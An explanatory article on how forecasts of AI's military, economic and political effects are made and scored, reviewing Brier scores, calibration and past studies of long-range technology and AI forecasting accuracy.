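# Forecasting AI's Effects on War, the Economy and Civil Society, and How Far to Trust the Experts

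## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is judged

Forecasting the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how and when the technology will affect armies, economies and political life. Defence ministries need such estimates before they order weapons that will stay in service for decades, finance ministries before they project tax revenue, and election authorities before they write rules for campaigns. None of them has as many comparable past cases to work from as a weather forecaster does. They rely instead on surveys of specialists, prediction markets, extrapolations from past progress, and written scenarios for the next few years.

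A forecast is a statement that something will happen by a given date, with a probability or a range attached. Its horizon is the time between making the forecast and that date. The table gives three invented examples, one for each domain, and splits each into the separate things that would have to come true.

| Forecast | Capability | Deployment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| War: by the end of 2030, drones that choose their own targets will cause more than half the casualties in at least one war | A drone can find and hit a target with its radio link jammed | An army buys such drones in huge numbers and lets its units use them | They kill and wound more people than artillery, mines and piloted drones together |
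| Economy: by the end of 2032, AI will have lifted yearly US productivity growth above 3% | Software can do most office tasks without supervision | Firms in many industries hand those tasks over and reorganise around the change | Output per hour worked grows faster in the national statistics |
| Civil society: in the 2028 US presidential election, AI-written messages will change the winner in at least one state | A chatbot can change voters' minds | Campaigns reach millions of undecided voters with it | Enough votes move to turn a result |

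### Capability, deployment and effect

The columns follow a distinction from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND. Capability means that a system that can do the task exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment means that people have built it into widely used products and routines. The societal effect begins when that use measurably changes productivity, jobs, security or politics.

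Splitting a forecast this way changes the probability a careful person should give it. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 90% chance that the office software will exist by 2032, a 60% chance that firms will adopt it widely in time if it exists, and a 40% chance that growth will pass 3% if they do. The last two are conditional forecasts, because each assumes that the previous step has happened. Multiplying the three gives about a 22% chance that all of this happens, so she should bet against the boom even though she is nearly sure of the technology.

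Much of the apparent disagreement between experts arises because they are forecasting different things. Sarma and colleagues point out that computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast effects, so a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major impact on labour until 2045 could both be right. Experts also disagree about how long the gaps are between capability, wide use and effects. American factories took up electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, but OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Some effects do not require wide use, because a handful of people can do harm with a dangerous capability in cyberattack or biology.

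### Scenarios, judgement and trends

A scenario is a connected account of how events could unfold, and it need not claim to be likely. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario about AI, was published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors. In it, AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. The authors gave median dates between 2028 and 2035 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, although readers could easily take the title for a prediction. They wrote that the story shows something like their mode, or most likely outcome, and later moved that statement from a footnote to the foreword.

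The most likely year for an event (the mode) can differ from the year by which its chance of having happened passes one half (the median). Take someone who gives 20% to AGI arriving in 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over the decades after. Their mode is 2027 and their median is 2030. A scenario set in 2027 would correctly reflect the year they think most likely, but they would still think it 80% likely that AGI does not arrive that year. Adding detail lowers the odds further. A story with ten turning points, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full.

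Forecasts proper come from two sources, judgement and the extrapolation of a trend, and most published numbers mix them. A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, shows this unusually clearly. METR scores AI systems by a "time horizon", which is unrelated to how far ahead a forecast looks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by the time a human expert needs for a task. A system with a 50% time horizon of five hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take the expert five hours. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than the human.

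In January 2026 the best measured model stood at about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she used her judgement to raise her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th percentile of around 40.

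Even the extrapolated part of a forecast depends on which past period's growth rate is used, and no graph can determine that choice. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a horizon of five hours in late November 2025 would grow to about 18 hours by the end of 2026. If it doubled every four months, which is closer to the recent pace, it would reach about 48 hours.

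### Calibration, overconfidence and base rates

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should happen. An overconfident forecaster states probabilities too close to 0 or 100%, or ranges too narrow, for her accuracy. For example, she may be right only 80% of the time when she says "95%", or give ranges that she expects to contain the true value 90% of the time but that contain it only half the time. Experts are often overconfident.

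Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts and is hard to judge from a single result. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours ran from her 20th to her 80th percentile, so she gave the answer a 40% chance of falling outside it. One miss would therefore be no evidence of overconfidence, though eight misses in ten such ranges would be.

A base rate is how often similar events have happened before, and forecasters use it as a starting point. If three of the last ten drone programmes in some army reached the troops on schedule, a forecaster would start the eleventh at 30%, then adjust for its particular strengths and problems. The hard part is deciding what counts as similar. A forecaster estimating the delay between AI's capabilities and its economic effects will start from decades if they compare AI with electric power, but from months if they compare it with consumer software. AGI has no earlier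 case to compare with, which is one reason experts looking at the same data disagree so widely.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

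| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

OpenAI aimed for ChatGPT to have 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it was only about to reach that number at the end of July 2026, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*. A target is not a forecast, but suppose three observers had treated it as one and given it probabilities of 90%, 60% and 50%. They would score 0.81, 0.36 and 0.25 respectively, and their scores would be the same if ChatGPT had never reached 1 billion. Asking for a range of dates instead of a yes or no would take near misses into account.

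Because the gap is squared, a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she thinks an event is 70% likely, and she is right about the odds. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is no better than if she knew nothing and said 50%.

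The score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration does not measure. Suppose there are ten questions, and five come out yes. A forecaster who says 50% to all ten is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished between them, and scores 0.25. A second forecaster says 80% to five of them, of which four happen, and 20% to the other five, of which one happens. She is just as well calibrated, but she scores 0.16 because she separated the likely events from the unlikely ones. A third sorts the questions the same way but says 99% and 1%. He scores 0.196, which is worse than 0.16 only because he was overconfident.

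Comparisons are fair only between people who answered the same questions, since anyone can score well on easy ones. Some scorers use Brier's original formula, which also counts the "no" side and so doubles every number given here. The larger difficulty with AI is that a forecast about 2040 can't be scored until 2040. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasting sites have good records on well-specified short-term questions, but nobody knows how much of that skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away.

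### Dates and criteria

A forecast can't be scored until someone can say whether the event happened. "AI will transform warfare" has no date, so the change may always still come and the forecast can never be proved wrong. "AI will cause mass unemployment by 2030" has a date but no threshold for mass unemployment. Resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event happened, supply one, for example "the official US unemployment rate will exceed 8% in at least one month before January 2031". Anyone could score that forecast, but it no longer tests whether AI caused the unemployment, since an ordinary recession could also make it come true. The invented election forecast has a worse version of this problem, because nobody can observe how a state would have voted without the messages.

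The score a forecast of AGI receives can depend heavily on the criteria for deciding whether AGI has arrived. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model it says likely marks the onset of AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Two months later the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard the group sets for an employee. Someone who forecast "AGI by the end of 2026" at 80% therefore scores 0.04 if OpenAI is the judge and 0.64 under a rule closer to Epoch's. Wording can also change the forecasts themselves. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level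 machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

It also matters who applies the rule. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI set itself the goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met it. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the company measured its own result, and its definition doesn't say how often the system must succeed. In November its agents were finishing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, and the definition doesn't settle whether that is enough. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

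Cotra's forecast had a date, a number and a named measure, but it was still hard to score because the measure became unreliable. By February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In March she called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. In May METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, a limit below nearly all of her January range. METR has since added longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now do work that takes a person about a week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is the top of her January range and well below her March figure. A strict judge might refuse to score either forecast, since the tasks have changed.

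### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI models now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the length of the tasks they can manage has lately doubled about every 3.6 months. The newest measurements are in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models do less well where no automatic check can tell a good answer from a bad one. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago it rated models "clearly below the bar".

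Deployment has moved quickly too. OpenAI passed 1 billion active users in July, by its own count, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. These figures measure deployment by counting users, so a student who asks one question a week counts as much as a worker whose office has reorganised around AI. METR likewise warns against reading a time horizon of eight hours as the automation of an eight-hour job, because its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, unlike the work in most jobs.

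Forecasts about AI go out of date just as quickly. In the spring of 2025 the leading model, OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, less than a twentieth of a working week. The researchers whose median answer was 2047 answered in 2023, before either measurement existed.

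## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

It is too early to check most forecasts about AI's effects, but many older forecasts about other technologies can now be checked. In the 1960s people published long lists of what would exist by 2000, and in the 1990s others did the same for 2020. A few researchers have since checked such forecasts, and the share they judged correct ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from how each researcher defined a correct forecast, so anyone who applies one of these figures to AI forecasts needs to know the definition behind it.

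### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurology. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight judges with backgrounds in science and industry to rate each forecast from 1 (most accurate) to 5 (least accurate). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, which meant that the innovation had arrived. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 of the hundred met that standard.

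The judges gave their highest marks to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers. The lowest marks went to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive missile defence. About 80% of forecasts about computing and communications were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright's explanation was that computers and communications had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years by 1967, so forecasters who expected those trends to continue did well.

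Kahn and Wiener were much more confident in their list than its record justified. They wrote that someone responsible could be found to argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser, who studied the record of long-range forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to happen. The book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, supports his reading. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which allows odds of up to five to one, or about 83%, and they must have rated the main hundred higher than that. A forecaster who gave each of the hundred a 90% chance and saw 45 come true would have a Brier score of 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. On a milder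 reading, with a 75% chance for each, the score would still be 0.34.

### Forecasts that had to get the date right

In 2013, Fye and three colleagues published a study of about 300 technology forecasts, which they had collected for the US defence department's research office. Each forecast named a year and succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. A forecast made in 1990 about 2020 has a horizon of 30 years, so it could be off by up to nine years and would succeed if the event happened between 2011 and 2029. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39% of the time, and longer ones 14% of the time.

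Carie Mullins, one of the four, applied the same rule to a new sample for Open Philanthropy in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). The sample came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including Kahn and Wiener's book, the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* and several United Nations projections. These contained 761 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and were specific enough to check. The researchers could establish what had happened for 435 of them, of which 152 (35%) had succeeded. The success rate was about the same at every distance: 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. In the earlier study, accuracy had fallen with distance, as it does for political experts, whose forecasts Philip Tetlock found to be little better than chance five years out.

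The line is flat partly because the rule lets longer forecasts pass with larger errors. A ten-year forecast can be off by up to three years either way, and a 30-year forecast by up to nine.

Mullins compared the 35% with how often a blind guess would succeed. The guesser picks a horizon at random between 1 and 36 years, and the event is equally likely to fall in any of 59 years. A guess t years ahead has a window of 1 + 0.6t years, so its chance of success is (1 + 0.6t)/59, which averages about 21% over all 36 horizons. This slightly overstates the guesser's success rate, because it assumes that every event happens at some point, and many of the forecast events never did.

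Some methods beat the guess comfortably and others did not:

| Method | Succeeded | Checked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating a measured trend | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Computer models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 | 61 | 16% |

The statistics do not support Mullins's conclusion that every method did better than guessing, because the experts' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from guesses. The test looked for methods that were significantly worse than a guess, and the experts, at 16 or 17% depending on whether a few outliers are included, were not. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so it would be rash to judge experts in general by them.

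### Military forecasts for 2020

The most encouraging result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) by Kott and Perconti, two officials who ran the US Army's research laboratory. They assessed whether such forecasts were good enough to guide research spending, since a major weapon can take 20 years from concept to first use and the science behind it another ten. They found five works from the 1990s that described military technology in or around 2020: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army planning project, and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. From these they drew 81 statements about land warfare, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided".

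Ten judges scored the statements from 0 to 1, with partial credit for forecasts that were partly right. Judges skipped subjects outside their field, so between four and ten people scored each statement. When judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti decided the score, usually siding with the majority but giving extra weight to whoever knew the field best. A statement scored 1 if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically advanced country had built and tested a working system, put one on sale, or used one, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

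As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology were more accurate. The 38 statements about sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87. The 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65, and those about weapons fired at a visible target averaged 0.50.

Examples of hype about physical weapons are easy to find. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, recounts that the US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, which fires projectiles electromagnetically, before cancelling it in 2021. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army declared of a missile-defence system that "all major engineering problems have been solved". Kahn and Wiener put cheap missile defence on their list a year later. The Army eventually opened one missile-defence site, in 1975, and closed it within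 months. The article's cases were picked to illustrate over-optimism, so they cannot be used to estimate how common it is. Some forecasters were also more cautious. O'Hanlon, for example, predicted that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms by 2020.

Kott believes that physical weapons can be forecast too, if the forecaster works from measurements. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019), he plots the energy a weapon can direct at its target each second, relative to its weight, for everything from medieval archers to modern tanks. This ratio doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. This fits the good results Mullins found for trend extrapolation. But Kott fitted these trends in hindsight, and a forecaster who had extended the old trend in 1830 would have been badly wrong.

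### Why the results run from 14% to 76%

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Judges' average rating showed that it had arrived | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Happened within 30% of the horizon either side of the stated year | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 on technology, population, the economy and other subjects | Same as Fye and colleagues | 35% |
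| Kott and Perconti | 81 on land warfare, forecast in the 1990s for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in trial use by 2020 | 76% (average score) |

The rules differ most in how they treat dates. Suppose a forecaster in 1990 expected a device by 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Fye's team would mark the forecast wrong because the device came 15 years early, while Kott and Perconti would mark it right because the device existed by 2020. If the device had arrived in 2025 instead, Fye's team would mark the forecast right and Kott and Perconti would mark it wrong. The 1964 RAND report contains an extreme case, a forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, when the bazooka had entered service in 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast, but read literally, it fails their rule by decades and would pass Kott and Perconti's.

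Mullins's figures give a rough idea of how much the date matters. Of the 423 forecasts left after removing 12 outliers, the event had happened at some time in 236 (56%), but inside the window in only 152 (36%). Requiring the right date therefore lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points. A small study of mental health care by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) also counted a forecast as right if the event had happened by the end of the period. By that measure, 13 of its 18 thirty-year forecasts (72%) were right.

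The other 20 points between 56% and 76% are harder to explain. Nearly half the Army statements concerned information technology, the easiest subject in both studies that looked at it separately. The standard for a correct forecast was also low, since a system only had to have been tested, even if no army had bought it. Kott and Perconti chose that standard because armies often wait for a war before they buy, and they did not want to penalise a technology forecaster for failing to foresee the war. Some of the statements were also easy to fulfil, such as the forecast that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s.

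There is as much reason to doubt the 14% figure as the 76%. Kott and Perconti point out that Fye's team excluded forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so the figure covers horizons of roughly 11 to 20 years and can't be compared directly with results for 2020 or 2000. Using the same rule, Mullins found that 37% of technology forecasts at ten years or more succeeded. Open Philanthropy had chosen those documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may explain some of the improvement. Because the success rate can more than double with a change of sample, it is a weak base rate.

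*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), written for the NATO Defense College, keeps the original study's figure, putting accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. The "or better" comes from that study's looser definitions. If a score of one half is enough, 81% of the statements pass. If a forecast only has to point towards research that has advanced and is still funded, 89% do. The last test hardly measures accuracy, since a field can attract money for decades precisely because the forecast device has not arrived.

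### What the scorers left out

Albright's judges rated all hundred of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, including the ambiguous ones. The Army and Open Philanthropy studies discarded forecasts that were too vague to judge, and nobody knows how including them would have changed the results. Kott and Perconti dropped phrases such as "growing role of information", which any judge would probably have rated correct. They also dropped whole works that had no clear date, including one they considered prescient. Mullins's study lost fewer forecasts to vagueness than to unknown outcomes. About 43% of the total were clear enough to judge, but the researchers could not establish whether they had come true.

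Scorers also differed in how they handled hedged forecasts. When a writer in the 1990s said that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, Kott and Perconti rewrote this as a flat statement that it would be available. This could penalize a cautious forecaster for a miss he had warned about, or give him full credit for something he had called only possible. O'Hanlon had discussed his uncertainties at length, but the scoring left out all of that discussion. Mullins read "likely" and "probably" as "will" and excluded forecasts that used "may" or "could". As a result, these studies can show how often forecasts came true but almost nothing about calibration, because either the forecasters gave no probabilities or the scorers removed them. Kahn and Wiener's remark about 90 to 95% is a rare exception.

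The choice of judges also affects how convincing the military study is. All ten were civilian US Army employees in senior technical posts, and the two men who settled their disagreements ran an Army laboratory. People in those jobs know better than most whether a sensor works, but they have also spent their careers on the kind of research that the forecasts recommended, and the paper concludes that such forecasts are useful for managing research budgets. There is no sign that anyone adjusted a score to favor the forecasts, but the 0.76 would be more convincing if the panel had included some outsiders.

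The most serious gap in these studies is that they leave out technologies nobody predicted. They all start from a list of forecasts and count how many came true, rather than starting from the technologies that appeared and counting how many had been forecast. Suppose a planner in 1995 predicted ten new devices and eight existed by 2020. Her hit rate is 80%. If twenty new devices mattered by then, including her eight, she also missed twelve, but no score in this literature would reflect that. Kott and Perconti call this a far more profound limitation than their other difficulties and consider a missed technology as serious as a false alarm, since an enemy may have built it.

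A forecast can be right about a device and still miss what was new about it. Many of the 81 statements on their own list describe drones, as scouts, jammers, radio relays and swarms of flying bombs, but none mentions the cheap civilian drones, bought from shops, that Islamic State fighters used to drop grenades in Iraq in 2016 and 2017. Mullins's sample, meanwhile, contains no forecasts that something would not happen by a certain date, so it could not include errors like Vannevar Bush's. Bush, the architect of American science policy, judged in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years.

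### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

The argument over how to score old predictions sharpened when people began using the results to defend or attack forecasts about AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that people who make such claims about the distant future have a poor record. Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to check the record of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose writers who were famous for their stories to avoid selecting people because their predictions had come true. Arb used only their non-fiction.

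Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) reports that, among predictions looking at least 30 years ahead, Asimov was right on 44%, Clarke on 47% and Heinlein on 32%. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their telephone screens, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assumed the author's usual horizon. Karnofsky calls the overall record mediocre but far from hopeless. He distinguishes overconfidence from an inability to predict, and says Kahn and Wiener, who were right on 45%, were only overconfident.

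Dan Luu, an engineer who writes about computing, reached a much harsher verdict. He chose futurists from a Wikipedia list and graded their predictions as written. By his grading, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil's admirers claim that he is right 86% of the time, but Luu got 7% by grading a list of predictions that one of them cited as evidence.

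Luu also criticized Karnofsky's figures, which leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. Luu counts near misses as wrong. If ambiguous cases are counted as wrong too, which is stricter than Luu's own rule, Asimov falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke from 47% to 40% and Heinlein from 32% to 28%. These scores are still several times Kurzweil's, and Luu accepts that the three novelists come out well ahead of his futurists. His more damaging complaint is that Arb accepted some statements that Luu would not call predictions, such as one that computers "may well" come to be used fully to foster human creativity.

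People can use the same ratings and still disagree about how many predictions came true. Volunteers rated 105 predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from true to false. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three rounded to "true". *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, uses the same data and counts 14 for which "true" was the most common rating. The reply also objects to treating everything short of "true" as false. A prediction for 2010 that comes true in 2011 is technically wrong, but it is much more useful than one for 1965 that has still not come true in 2010.

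Scorers also have to allow for how hard each prediction was. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, but Luu explains that he did so mostly by betting against other people's dramatic predictions. Arb did rate difficulty, and on the hardest predictions Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. But these ratings are guesses, made decades later, about what seemed obvious at the time. Muehlhauser raises the same problem with Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the hundred innovations were, so it is hard to say whether 45% is impressive.

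The choice of scoring method depends on how the forecast will be used. A ministry that has to order equipment by a certain year needs the prediction to be right as written, including the date, so Luu's low scores are the better guide. Someone deciding whether a technology deserves attention can tolerate an error of ten years, and Karnofsky's evidence is enough to show that long-range predictions are worth considering, though not to justify much confidence in any one of them.

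### Devices and what people do with them

Nearly all of this evidence is about capability, not deployment or effects. Albright's judges assessed whether an innovation had arrived, and Kott and Perconti assessed whether a tested system existed. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out all their five sources' forecasts about how armies would fight in 2020.

Arb's scores allow a rough comparison between the stages, because Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from those about how it would interact with the economy or with culture. Karnofsky gives figures for all predictions and for the purely technical ones, and subtracting one from the other leaves the rest:

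| Writer | Right about technology | Right about technology's interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three were less accurate about technology's wider effects than about the technology itself, with combined success rates of 35% and 51%. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, but Mullins found a similar gap using a different sample and scoring rule. In that sample, 37% of forecasts about technology succeeded, compared with 17 of 91 (19%) about the economy, which is slightly below the rate for a blind guess. Some of that may be due to method, since more than half the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did poorly in general.

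A correct forecast of a technology can lead to a wrong forecast of its effect. Dixon foresaw, roughly correctly, that telephone lines would become much cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them. He also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread even faster than they did, and Luu points out that this should have led him to expect that few people would want the extra lines.

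Military forecasters face the same difficulty. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* criticizes NATO's current long-range forecast for treating technology as an outside force acting on politics, when institutions and cultures also shape what becomes of it. Connable (2026) argues in *Betting on blue* that NATO lacks the real-world data on land warfare it needs to make good forecasts for its weapons purchases. Kott and Perconti's 76% is a score for forecasts about prototypes, so a planner can't use it as the chance that some AI weapon will change how her army fights by 2040.

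## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since 1950, when Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a machine would pass as human in conversation about 30% of the time. Most later predictions were too vague or too distant to score. Since 2016 forecasters have also answered precise questions about what AI would be able to do within a few years, and many of those answers can now be checked.

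### The first sixty years

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions, made from the 1950s onwards, of when AI would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the author gave a range. The predictions often differed by fifty years.

The paper tested two old jokes about AI forecasting. The first, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, seems unfair, since only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be tested (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The data gave more support to the second, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%).

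Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from amateurs', came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they used to identify experts actually recorded how each prediction had been reached. The entry "expert authority" apparently meant that the prediction rested on an expert's intuition, with no argument or model behind it. Several people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

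When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the author's field, 54% of those by researchers working on AGI put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by everyone else. Half of the last group's predictions put AI more than 75 years away. The samples are small, but Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last.

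That preference is a bad sign, because predictions of "twenty years" made in 1965 and in 2005 can't both be right. It is weak evidence, though. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that people sometimes had different events in mind when they wrote about AI arriving.

By 2012 the dates of 15 predictions had passed, and all 15 had been too early. Until AI arrives, this is the only way a prediction can be shown to be wrong. A prediction of AI by 1980 failed in 1980, but nobody can yet show that a prediction of 2060 is too late. Forecasts of any technology will therefore always look too optimistic until it arrives.

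### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best test so far of forecasts about AI comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. The institute recruited 169 people to estimate the risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who forecast the next few years well also held distinctive views about the distant future.

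Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening so soon, and domain experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores on this question, where lower is better, are (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%.

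The participants also forecast AI's scores on three standard tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result, and the Brier score it implies if each result is treated as a yes-or-no event.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Brier score | Domain experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Result on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
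| Result on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Result on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone would be little evidence of poor forecasting. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not independent. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four, so anyone who underestimated it in 2022 was bound to be wrong on every line of the table.

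Experts had an advantage on AI, but across all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been around the 3rd percentile of participants.

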